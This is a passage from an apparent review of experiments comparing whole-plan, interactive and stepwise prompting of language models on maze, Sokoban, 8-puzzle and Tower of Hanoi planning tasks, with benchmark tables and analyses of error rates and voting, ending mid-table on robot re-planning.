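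For a newer benchmark, *Lost in the Grid*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) played random moves on their own mazes and Sokoban levels, with a limit of three times the length of a reference solution. Random play solved 7.4% of the mazes and 0.5% of the Sokoban levels. Their mazes have shortest solutions of 2 to 17 moves, so the maze figure applies only roughly to ING-VP, where it would correspond to about 4 of the 50 mazes. With whole plans on text, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 5 mazes and GPT-4o solved 6, which is not much better than random play, while Claude solved 14, which is well above it.

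A second problem is that the samples are small. Claude's overall lead of 24 to 7 on text is too large to put down to chance, but its 14 to 7 lead on the mazes alone is not. If the two formats were equally good, a gap as large as the one on the mazes would appear in about one test in ten. Claude's lead on text is clearest on eight queens, at 9 to 0, but there the rules let a whole plan contain illegal squares without penalty.

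In three of the maze results in the table above, the gap between whole-plan and stepwise prompting is too large to be chance, but the better method varied. Claude, given images, solved 14 mazes with whole plans and none stepwise. Gemini, given text, solved 5 with whole plans and 17 stepwise, and GPT-4o, given images, solved 1 with whole plans and 10 stepwise.

Many of the failures also happened before any planning began. Zhang, Guo and colleagues sorted 555 of Claude's failed whole-plan answers by cause. With images, 55% came from misperceiving the picture. With text, 58% came from misreading the instructions or the characters that represent the level. Planning errors made up about 42% in both cases. ING-VP's scores depend so much on whether the model understood the level that they are a weak guide to which format is better for planning.

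### Resuming a broken plan on the 8-puzzle

A year later, Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested stronger models on a harder task. They drew 50 random 8-puzzles, ten from each of five difficulty bands. The hardest 8-puzzles need 31 moves. They tested GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and Llama 3.1 8B without code execution or other tools, and limited each response to 64,000 tokens and 30 minutes. A plan failed if it made any illegal move or returned to an earlier board.

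The whole-plan prompts came in three versions. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when the prompt gave only the rules, 22% when it added three worked examples, and 30% when it added three examples of a search procedure that scores each possible move. GPT-5-mini solved at most 8% with any version. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle with the rules-only prompt and none with the others, and Llama solved none. Gemini and Llama failed mostly through illegal moves, which suggests that they did not track the board correctly.

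When a plan failed, Schepanowski and Ling let the model re-plan from the last board before the failure, up to three more times. In the "repeat" condition, the prompt presented that board as a new puzzle. In the "specific" condition, it also described what had gone wrong. The "suggestive" condition added the length of the shortest solution from that board.

In one run, GPT-5-mini solved a puzzle this way after two failed plans. Its first plan had 16 moves. The first 13 were legal, but the 14th would have moved a tile that was not next to the gap. The model then received the correct board and a message naming the illegal move. Its second plan failed after six legal moves, and its third, which had seven moves, solved the puzzle.

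The table compares each model's best result from a single whole plan with its best result after resuming. Averages cover solved puzzles only.

| Model | Best score, one whole plan | Best score after resuming | Tokens per solved puzzle | Moves made (fewest possible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 30% | 68% | 75,284 | 49 (21) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2% | 18% | 58,651 | 31 (20) |
| GPT-5-mini | 8% | 18% | 44,272 | 28 (19) |
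| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | – | – |

GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% with the search examples and suggestive feedback. It averaged 24 minutes per solved puzzle and used more than twice as many moves as necessary.

That condition gave the model a correct board, extra attempts, an account of its error and a hint, and any of these could have raised the score. The extra attempts alone could have raised it a lot. A model with an independent 30% chance of success on each attempt would succeed at least once in four attempts 1 − 0.7⁴ = 76% of the time. The true figure for four fresh attempts would be lower, because some puzzles are too hard for the model to solve on any attempt. Even so, the 68% score isn't enough to conclude that seeing the correct board helped.

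The repeat condition is a fairer control because it leaves out the error message and the hint. In this condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from solving one puzzle to solving nine. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, four independent attempts per puzzle would solve about four of the 50 puzzles. Gemini therefore probably gained something from the corrected board, but the 2% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on one solved puzzle. A stricter control would give the model the same number of attempts, each starting from the original board.

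More feedback did not always help. When the prompt contained worked examples, both GPT-5 models solved fewer puzzles as the feedback became more detailed. GPT-5-mini's best result and one of Gemini's two best came with no feedback.

### One legal move at a time

Schepanowski and Ling also ran a stepwise condition, in which each prompt contained the current board, a list of the legal moves and the model's previous move. The model replied with one number, and the program moved that tile. No model solved any puzzle within the limit of 50 moves, which was well above the 31 that the hardest boards require.

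GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 92% of runs and Llama in 86%. GPT-5-mini looped less often and reached the 50-move limit in 68% of its runs, but it made little progress. On average, it made almost 47 legal moves and brought the board only about six steps closer to the goal. Schepanowski and Ling measured progress by Manhattan distance, which adds up how many cells each tile is from its proper place. Every move changes this total by exactly one, so about 56% of GPT-5-mini's moves reduced it, compared with about half for a player moving at random. At GPT-5-mini's rate, they estimate, a typical puzzle could take well over 100 moves.

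The rules of the test partly explain the zero, so it is weaker evidence against stepwise prompting than it looks. A run ended as soon as any board repeated, so a player couldn't undo a bad move. This removed the usual advantage of stepwise prompting in a reversible puzzle. Without undoing a move, the shortest route back to an earlier board is 12 moves, which take the gap three times around a two-by-two block.

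Under such a rule, the model can hardly recover from most errors. Its only record of earlier play was also its last move. The prompt included an instruction not to undo that move, but no warning that returning to an older board would end the run.

Even allowing for these rules, some of the failures were real mistakes. In a run that Schepanowski and Ling print in full, Llama slid tile 1 into the gap and then straight back, although the prompt included its previous move and an instruction not to undo it. Any run that looped in fewer than 12 moves must have broken the same instruction.

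Whole plans also had to obey the rule against loops, and GPT-5-Thinking still solved 30% of the puzzles that way. But a model writing a whole plan can abandon a line of moves in its reasoning before it answers, whereas in this stepwise test it couldn't take back a move it had already made. The 30% also came from a prompt with three examples of systematic search, which the stepwise prompt lacked. The stepwise prompt was closer to the plain one, with which GPT-5-Thinking solved about four of the 50 puzzles, and the difference between four and the stepwise test's zero could be chance.

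The experiment does show that these models chose badly even when they were given the true board and the legal moves, so errors in tracking the state could no longer cause illegal moves. A better test of the format would let the models revisit boards, show them which boards they had already visited, and limit only the total number of moves.

### Newer models on Sokoban and mazes

The random-play figures above come from GridProbe, a benchmark that Zhang, Tan and colleagues released in November 2026. They tested GPT-6.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash and five smaller open models on 225 mazes and 225 Sokoban levels with one to three boxes. Half of the Sokoban levels have reference solutions of 19 moves or more, much longer than those in ING-VP.

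This comparison is also better controlled. Both formats have a limit of three times the length of the reference solution, and both end when a push makes a Sokoban level unsolvable. Both prompts ask for moves without an explanation, though reasoning models can still reason before they answer.

At each turn of the interactive format, the model receives the current board and a list of its past moves. It can give up to three moves before it receives the board again, so the format is not strictly stepwise. The table compares this format with whole-plan prompting for the two commercial models and the two strongest open ones.

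| Model and input | Sokoban, whole plan | Sokoban, up to 3 moves per turn | Mazes, whole plan | Mazes, up to 3 moves per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1, text | 66.2% | 85.3% | 82.2% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6.1, images | 61.8% | 81.3% | 89.3% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, text | 80.0% | 84.0% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, images | 82.2% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, text | 8.9% | 32.4% | 48.9% | 84.4% |
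| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, images | 1.3% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 46.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, text | 0% | 5.3% | 28.4% | 65.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B, images | 0% | 0.4% | 10.2% | 8.9% |

The results are far more consistent than those from 2024. Across all seven models, the interactive format did better in 12 of the 14 maze comparisons, and in the other two the formats differed by less than two percentage points. The interactive format also did better in Sokoban for every model that solved more than a few levels.

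State tracking accounts for much of the pattern. Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested it separately by giving each model a board and a list of 5 to 20 moves and asking for the player's position after each move. With images, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the right final position every time and GPT-6.1 did so 88% of the time. With text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right 60% of the time. In Sokoban, Gemini gained 4.9 points from being shown the board again, GPT-6.1 gained 19.5 and Qwen gained 23.5.

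Theory predicts this for models that track the state badly but choose moves well. Models that do both badly gain little. Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct was right 3% of the time in the text version of the tracking test and usually couldn't predict the result of even one move. It solved 0.4% of Sokoban levels interactively, about the same as random play.

*PACE* (2026) describes the same weakness in other visual puzzles. When models make several moves without a new observation, the position they track drifts from the real one, and they begin to move into walls.

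Theory also predicts that feedback helps less when errors are permanent. On text, the interactive format eliminated 80% of GPT-6.1's failures in mazes but only 57% in Sokoban. Gemini 3.8 Flash had few failures in mazes to begin with, and the interactive format eliminated all of them. In Sokoban, it eliminated about a fifth of Gemini's failures on text and just over a quarter on images. Of the two models' 140 failed interactive Sokoban runs, 131 ended with a push that made the level unsolvable.

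Whole plans can also contain loops. In Sokoban, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct never produced a usable whole plan because it repeated the same short cycle of moves until it reached its token limit. Its score of zero in that format reflects a failure to finish an answer and does not measure the quality of its plans.

Training on complete solutions did not improve performance. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 8,000 Sokoban levels with solutions from a conventional solver. On text, its whole-plan score fell from 8.9% to 5.8% and its interactive score from 32.4% to 18.7%. The trained model gave an average of 2.8 moves per turn, up from 2.3, and left the level unsolvable in more of its runs.

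Reading the picture correctly made a larger difference. Printing row and column numbers beside the board raised the untrained model's whole-plan score on maze images from 13.8% to 38.7%. This gain of 25 points required no change of format, while switching to the interactive format added 33 points. A comparison on images can therefore reflect how well a model reads the picture as much as how well it plans.

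GridProbe leaves open whether asking for exactly one move per turn would work as well as asking for up to three. Seeing the board more often did not clearly help GPT-6.1, which solved 88% of Sokoban levels presented as text when it could give up to seven moves per turn. The paper also leaves open how much of the gain comes from extra reasoning, since a level with a 19-move solution gives the model up to 22 turns in which to reason.

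Interactive runs can take hours. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tests models on grid-based logic puzzles, in one call or with tools for making moves, checking the board and starting again. Its 1,602 interactive runs averaged 57 turns and 40 minutes, and the longest lasted more than 14 hours.

The 2025 experiment is still the latest evidence on sliding tiles. No one appears to have tested both formats on the 8-puzzle or 15-puzzle with models released in 2026, so it is unknown whether the newest models would still fail to solve any puzzles when prompted for one move at a time.

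## Tower of Hanoi under four ways of asking

The Tower of Hanoi makes it easier to separate the effect of the prompting format from that of the puzzle, which is hard when a study compares formats across several puzzles. Researchers have given language models the same puzzle in four ways, asking for the full list of moves, for a program that prints the moves, for one move at a time with a record of all earlier moves, and for one move at a time with almost no record but a vote among several answers. They can also make the puzzle longer without changing its rules. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 at 7 disks and 1,048,575 at 20.

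### The full list of moves

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely reported Apple paper, asked reasoning models for complete solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, among others, and analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per answer. An answer was correct if every move was legal and the last one completed the tower, even if it took more moves than necessary.

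With its reasoning mode on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 5-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, but it almost never solved puzzles with 8 or more disks. DeepSeek R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time and failed at 9 disks. Shojaee and colleagues call this a collapse, and it is more sudden than the compounding formula predicts. If a model completes 31 moves 98% of the time and its error rate per move stays constant, it should complete the 255 moves of the 8-disk puzzle 85% of the time.

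The first wrong move usually came early, typically around move 100 of the 10-disk puzzle and between moves 40 and 50 of the 8-disk puzzle. With 12 disks, Claude failed before move 50, although it got past move 100 with 10 disks. This is surprising because the shortest 12-disk solution begins with the same 1,023 moves as the shortest 10-disk solution. Unless the difference was chance, Claude's per-step accuracy must depend on the size of the whole task, since it made mistakes on moves that it got right in a smaller puzzle.

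Random sampling doesn't explain the collapse either. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek R1's temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of words, it did slightly worse and already failed at 8 disks. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the sizes they couldn't solve, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with the standard solution method in the prompt. To move n disks, the method moves the top n − 1 disks to the spare rod, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. It moves each group of n − 1 disks in the same way, down to a single disk. The models failed at about the same sizes as before. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out a known procedure as well as finding one.

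Critics replied that models already know this famous method, so repeating it adds nothing. Shojaee and colleagues responded by running the same test on Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap sides, and again found no meaningful improvement. But the procedure they supplied was a trial-and-error search, which leaves the model to discover the right moves, so this is a weak test of whether a model can follow instructions.

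Raju and Netrapalli ran a cleaner version as one of their eight repetitive tasks. They asked for the first moves of a 10-disk puzzle and supplied a simple rule for choosing the disk, which is to write the move number in binary and find the last 1. Move 12 is 1100, and its last 1 is the third digit from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew. Their error formula fits the decline, which they take as evidence against a breakdown of reasoning itself.

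### The dispute over output length

Critics also argued that the models had reached their output limits. The first version of one reply, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, stated that the Hanoi tests "systematically exceed" these limits at the sizes where models failed. That calculation assumed that a model writes out its whole list of moves again at every step. The revised version, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), drops this assumption and counts 10 tokens per move and one list per answer.

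| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens at 10 per move |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 |

By this count, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks but not 13. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, count 8 tokens per move and also find that 13 disks don't fit. The models failed at 7 to 9 disks, where the list needs about 5,000 tokens or fewer, although the three write that the limit matches the point of failure. The answer would fit easily even with the 10,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning that Khan and colleagues add for moderately hard puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed all puzzles with more than 12 disks from their results.

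Lawsen's remaining objection is that models stop early by choice. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long. This may explain some failures, but Shojaee and colleagues can't show how many, because they analysed only answers in the requested format. Stopping early would not put a wrong move in the list, though, and the lists they analysed typically contained one within the first 100 moves or so.

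*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested the objection that models fail because the required output is too long. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a fixed number of moves per call and started each new call from the position the last one had reached, so every answer was short. They ran ten trials at each size from 3 to 10 disks, and the model still failed consistently from about 8 disks. Output length therefore can't be the main cause of those failures.

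### A program instead of a list

Lawsen also changed the question, asking for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen gives no exact scores and says the budget did not allow enough trials for a firm statistical result.

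This is still whole-plan prompting, but a computer carries out the steps. The model has to know the method, which fits in a few lines of code, but doesn't have to track the disks. Lawsen's result therefore agrees with the Apple experiment in one respect. The models knew how to solve the puzzle but failed when they had to carry out the solution themselves.

Khan and colleagues argue more broadly for giving models tools. They compare a model without code execution to a person forced to copy out thousands of steps by hand. Their experiments provide no direct evidence on the Tower of Hanoi because they used River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. Without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini sometimes classified solvable versions as impossible. With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs. Its first method was wrong, but it ran a simulation,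 found the error and switched to another method. GPT-4o had the same tool and also started with a wrong method, but it did not detect the error and returned an invalid solution. Running code helped o4-mini partly by giving it feedback on its plan.

Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to measure reasoning, and that code for these puzzles is probably in the models' training data. Reproducing that code is little evidence that a model can follow a long chain of steps. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it also limits what we can conclude from it about planning in practice, where someone who only needs the solution would do better to ask for a program.

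### One move per call with the full history

If models fail because they lose track of the disks, showing them the position after every move should help. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, October 2025) tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1, both without their reasoning modes. The model moved a disk by calling a tool, and the game blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Each prompt included all earlier moves, and the model could write a justification for its choice. The instructions included a worked example with three disks but no general method.

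The same models also wrote complete lists for puzzles of up to 8 disks. No list reached the 30,000-token limit, which is further evidence that length was not the problem at these sizes. Success collapsed in both formats as the number of disks grew, but at fewer disks in the stepwise format.

The stepwise runs failed mainly by looping, which became more common with more disks. The theory of loops covers a planner that gets an identical prompt each time it returns to a position, but these models looped even though the growing history made each prompt different. In about 40% of returns to a position at 8 disks, the model repeated a sequence of moves it had already tried from there.

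Su and colleagues also examined whether the models were playing at random or following a fixed but wrong habit. A position in the Tower of Hanoi has three legal moves unless all the disks are on one rod, in which case it has two. For the positions with three, they counted how often the model chose each move and compared the result with the choices of a perfect player and of a random one. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

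JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M),

where M is the average of the two distributions P and Q, and KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) log₂(P(x) / M(x)) over all choices x. It is 0 if the two players choose identically and 1 if their choices never overlap.

In a position with one best move, a model that always picks that move has a divergence of 0 from the perfect player and 0.46 from the random one. A model that always picks the same wrong move has a divergence of 1 from the perfect player but the same 0.46 from the random one. If a model started to guess, its divergence from the random player would fall towards 0. In the experiment, both divergences grew with the number of disks, which suggests that the models followed fixed patterns of moves that suited the puzzle less and less.

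Su and colleagues did not repeat their runs, so the exact size at which each format collapsed is uncertain. A model that solves a given size 70% of the time will fail a single run 30% of the time. Having few runs also distorts the policy comparison. If a model visits a position only once, it appears to choose one move there 100% of the time, even if it picked that move at random. Repeated loops are better evidence of a fixed habit because the model had several chances to choose differently.

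### Memorised solutions

The models may have done better when asked for the full list of moves than for single moves because their training data included the solutions. Solutions to small Tower of Hanoi puzzles are common on the web, and Su and colleagues point out that a model asked for the whole list could reproduce one from memory. A high score with 4 or 5 disks might therefore reflect memorization more than planning.

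Reciting a memorized solution also helps less once a stepwise run has gone wrong. An n-disk puzzle has 3ⁿ legal positions, and the shortest solution passes through only 2ⁿ of them. That is 8 of 27 positions (30%) with 3 disks, and 256 of 6,561 (4%) with 8 disks. After a wrong move, the model will often be in a position that no published solution contains, a difficulty that also occurs in imitation learning.

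Other results suggest that familiarity with a puzzle matters. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but typically went wrong by the fourth move of a River Crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in the training data. But the difference could also come from the rules, since River Crossing allows more choices at each step.

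Raju and Netrapalli's test controls for memory better than the others. They numbered the disks in random order instead of by size, so a memorised list of moves would give the wrong disk numbers. The collapse still occurred. Memory may raise scores on small puzzles, but a lack of memorised solutions isn't needed to explain why models fail on long ones. Measuring how much memory contributes to the gap between the two formats would require running both with shuffled numbers or from unusual starting positions.

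### One move per call with a vote

In November 2025, a system called MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle in 1,048,575 moves without an error. The system, described in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), uses separate calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode. Each call handles one move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the reply must give the next move and the resulting position. The program copies that move and position into the next prompt and discards the rest of the reply.

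Unlike ordinary stepwise prompting, where the game supplies the new position, MAKER has the model update the position itself after every move, so a single mistake would carry into all later calls. Meyerson and colleagues prevent this by holding a vote on each move. The program collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two replies count as the same answer only if both the move and the new position match.

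The effect of the vote can be calculated. Suppose each reply is correct with probability p, and all the incorrect replies give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins by k, and swap every correct vote for a wrong one and vice versa. In the swapped sequence, the wrong answer wins by k. The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, because it has k more correct votes than wrong ones. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so the probability that the correct answer wins is

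1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

The probability of completing the puzzle is this number raised to the power of 2ⁿ − 1. With p = 0.99 and k = 3, a vote goes wrong about once in 970,000 moves. The 20-disk puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves, so the chance of finishing it without an error is 34%. With k = 4, a vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, and the chance rises to 99%.

| Lead required (k) | 20-disk success if p = 0.99 | 20-disk success if p = 0.999 |
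|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | Practically 0% | Practically 0% |
| 2 | Practically 0% | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a slightly larger one. A model that picks the right move 90% of the time would have a 98% chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle with a required lead of k = 8 votes.

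Voting works much less well on long replies. If p is 0.999 and each call must produce 10,000 moves, only about one reply in 22,000 is free of errors, and the program would have to collect a very large number of replies before the correct one led by k votes. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, this would cost more than 10,000 times as much as asking for one move per call.

MAKER also treats any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format as suspect, discards it before the vote, and asks again. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short replies, but about 1 in 10 for replies over 700 tokens. In one very long reply, the model wrongly decided early on that it could move disk 2, which had disk 1 on top of it. It then found three legal moves, although the instructions said there would be one, and kept repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

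These discards matter most when errors cluster on the same moves. The formula uses the same p for every move, which would spread wrong votes evenly over the puzzle. In the run, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than an even spread would predict, and the excess was smaller when MAKER discarded badly formatted replies instead of repairing them.

Meyerson and colleagues chose k = 3 for the full run, which therefore needed more than 3.1 million replies. Most moves took only the minimum number of votes, but the hardest, move 10,241, took 18. The prompt lists the disks on each rod from bottom to top. In the printed examples of wrong replies to this move, the model took the first disk listed on one rod to be the top one, then put disk 13 on that rod, although disk 2 was on top.

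A single move of this kind can matter more than the average error rate. If p were 0.6 on one move, a vote with k = 3 would get it right 77% of the time, so the whole run could not succeed more often than that. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes so that the replies don't all contain the same mistake.

### The strategy in MAKER's prompts

Whether MAKER planned its million moves depends on what the prompts told it. Every call received this strategy:

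- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one rod clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

This determines every move. After moving the smallest disk, the model compares the top disks on the other two rods and moves the smaller onto the larger, since the reverse is not allowed. If one of those rods is empty, the top disk on the other moves there. With two disks, the smaller disk goes to the middle rod, the larger goes to the right-hand rod, and the smaller then goes on top of it. The same two instructions solve the puzzle for any even number of disks.

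MAKER therefore executed a plan that its designers had put in the prompt, as Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to separate following clear instructions from devising a strategy, and they tested the first. They add that models most often suggest this strategy when asked to solve the puzzle without being given one, so a model could probably have supplied it in an earlier call, but the experiment did not include that step.

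The method also requires someone to divide the task into small steps in advance. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving for Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, object that this is unrealistic for most real work, where the boundaries between steps are irregular. They also object that collecting several replies for every step is expensive. Their own system still needs the sequence of steps in advance, because it assigns each move of the Tower of Hanoi solution to a fixed place on a grid.

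In a small additional experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini multiply two large numbers and decide for itself how to divide up the task. In separate calls, the model proposed ways to split a problem into two simpler ones, voted on the proposals, and solved the pieces and combined the results. With enough votes, the system got every multiplication of two 5-digit numbers right and about 95% of those with 6-digit numbers. This is a first sign that the method can work without a strategy from its designers, but there are well-known ways to split up multiplication, and finding them doesn't require searching through possible moves.

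### Why the two stepwise tests ended so differently

Two tests asked for one move per call. The one by Su and colleagues failed at 8 disks or fewer, and the one by Meyerson and colleagues succeeded at 20. The table also includes the tests that fall between them.

| Test | Moves per call | Strategy in prompt | Information in each call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shojaee and colleagues | All | Recursive method | Starting position | Collapse at around 7 to 9 disks |
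| Raju and Netrapalli | All those requested | Binary rule | Starting position | Collapse as the number of moves grows |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, single model | A fixed number | None | Current position | Failure from about 8 disks |
| Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, two models in dialogue | A fixed number | None | Latest moves and a shared memory | Trouble from 4 disks |
| Su and colleagues | One | None | Current position and all earlier moves | Collapse at fewer disks than with a full list |
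| Meyerson and colleagues | One | Clockwise rule | Current position and previous move | 20 disks solved |

MAKER's most conspicuous feature, the vote, makes 20 disks possible, but it isn't needed to explain the difference at 8 disks. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a single reply per move would complete the 8-disk puzzle 77% of the time and the 10-disk puzzle 36% of the time.

Voting would not necessarily have helped the models in Su and colleagues' test either, because it reinforces a repeated mistake. If a model chooses the right move 40% of the time and the same wrong move otherwise, a vote with k = 3 is right only 23% of the time, and a larger k lowers that further.

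The strategy probably made the largest difference. It lets the model compare two disks instead of working out how a move of the smallest disk affects a plan that may be hundreds of moves long. But it wasn't enough on its own, because models that received a strategy and had to write the whole list of moves still collapsed. The recursive method is harder to follow than the clockwise rule, since the model has to track its place in a series of nested steps. But Raju and Netrapalli's binary rule has no such nesting, and models using it still collapsed. Using separate calls, each with a fresh, short prompt, therefore seems to matter too.

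Controlled experiments on histories that contain errors suggest that the history may also have harmed Su and colleagues' models. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro took turns and shared a memory, they had trouble with 4 or more disks, and in most trials they made legal moves back and forth without progress. A single model that got a new prompt for each block of moves did better. However, the two copies also had to work out the current position from the latest moves, so the memory may not have been what hurt them. The single model still failed from about 8 disks, which shows that removing the history doesn't make up for lacking a strategy.

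Two simple experiments would help separate these causes. One would add the clockwise rule to Su and colleagues' prompts and change nothing else, and the other would remove the rule from MAKER's prompts. If adding the rule stopped the looping, the missing strategy would be the main cause, and if it didn't, the history would be the more likely cause.

### Newer models

There is little evidence on newer models. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nine puzzles, one of which is the Tower of Hanoi. It reports that performance on the Tower of Hanoi drops sharply once a solution is too long for a model to track the state. *LEAD* (2026) uses a one-move prompt much like MAKER's, which gives the model an intermediate position and asks for a move and the resulting state. No published study appears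 to compare all four formats on the strongest models of late 2026.

The limit of 7 to 9 disks therefore applies to models from early 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro has since written valid whole plans for much harder problems than those models could solve, so the strongest models can probably write longer Hanoi solutions too. But better reasoning will not remove the output limit. At 10 tokens per move, the full list of moves for 20 disks takes about 10.5 million tokens, ten times what Gemini 3 Pro Preview can hold in its context, while a program that solves the puzzle needs only a few lines.

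## Experiments that vary how often the model re-plans

The control horizon is the number of actions executed between calls to the model. Stepwise prompting has the shortest horizon, one action, and whole-plan prompting has the longest, the entire plan. An experiment that changed only the horizon could show whether performance improves steadily towards one end or peaks in between, but most experiments also change the number of calls, the amount of reasoning or the event that triggers a new plan.

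### One, five or ten moves at a time

In July 2026, Jiwatode and colleagues tested four open Qwen3 models at three horizons, requiring each response to contain exactly 1, 5 or 10 moves. The models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They played three maze games, two of them with keys and locked doors. Each game had five levels, on grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10.

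| Model | Levels won, 1 move per call | Levels won, 5 moves per call | Levels won, 10 moves per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 33.3% | 39.2% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.3% | 37.5% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 18.6% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.8% | 0% | 0.9% |
| All four | 17.8% | 26.2% | 31.0% |

The average rose with the horizon, but only the largest model clearly gained from a horizon longer than five moves. The smallest won almost nothing at any horizon.

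In GridProbe, by contrast, models did better with up to three moves per turn than with whole plans. The two results could both be right if the best horizon lies in the middle, because GridProbe did not test single moves and Jiwatode and colleagues did not test plans longer than ten moves.

The studies also differed in whether their prompts included the player's past moves. GridProbe's interactive prompts listed them, while those of Jiwatode and colleagues contained the rules, the possible actions and the current grid. Without past moves in the prompt, a model that gives one move per call can keep switching between routes, whereas a ten-move response commits it to one route for longer.

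Some of the gain may have nothing to do with planning. The share of runs that ended in a win, a loss or a timeout rose from 76.6% with one move per call to 82.9% with ten. Small models sometimes kept repeating the same reasoning without giving a usable answer, and a run with more calls gives them more chances to get stuck.

Turning on the models' reasoning mode affected the win rate much more than changing the horizon did. Averaged over all horizons, the models won 43.3% of levels with reasoning on and 7.8% with it off. The 8B model went from 14.4% to 70.0%, while the 0.6B model gained nothing. About 85% of all wins came with reasoning on, so the results for the three horizons mostly reflect models that reason before they answer.

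Reasoning also slowed play from about half a second per move to 86 seconds. Longer horizons reduced the average time per move from 53 seconds to 30. If a ten-move response had taken as long as a one-move response, the average would have fallen to about 5 seconds, so the models seem to have spent much longer on each ten-move response.

Jiwatode and colleagues ran each combination of settings only twice per level, so the result for any single level is unreliable. The totals are more reliable. The 8B model won 40 of 120 runs with one move per call and 65 of 120 with ten. But the experiments used small models and 15 levels in which only the player moves, and the best number of moves per call could be different for a model that rarely loses track of its position.

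### Re-planning in simulated robot tasks

In November 2025, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick as planners for a simulated robot arm. In four tasks, the arm had to move cubes, groceries or fruit into a basket or onto a plate, and objects moved only when the robot moved them. The model listed the pick and place actions and chose the coordinates for each placement. It had to follow rules about the order, such as putting the red box in before the grey one. A separate program worked out the arm's movements and rejected any that would cause a collision.

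Each combination of model and task had 50 starting arrangements, and all the planners began with the same plan for a given arrangement. The open-loop planner executed that plan without changes. The others re-planned whenever an action failed and also after a fixed number of actions, called the horizon. The horizon was two actions, half the length of the task, or its full length. With a horizon of two, the robot moved one object per turn. The re-planning prompts included the old plan and its outcome.

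The table averages the results over the 12 combinations of model and task. In the second column, k is the smallest number of actions that can complete the task.

| When the planner re-plans | Maximum calls | All objects in place | Order and sorting rules followed | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 42% | 67% | 25% |
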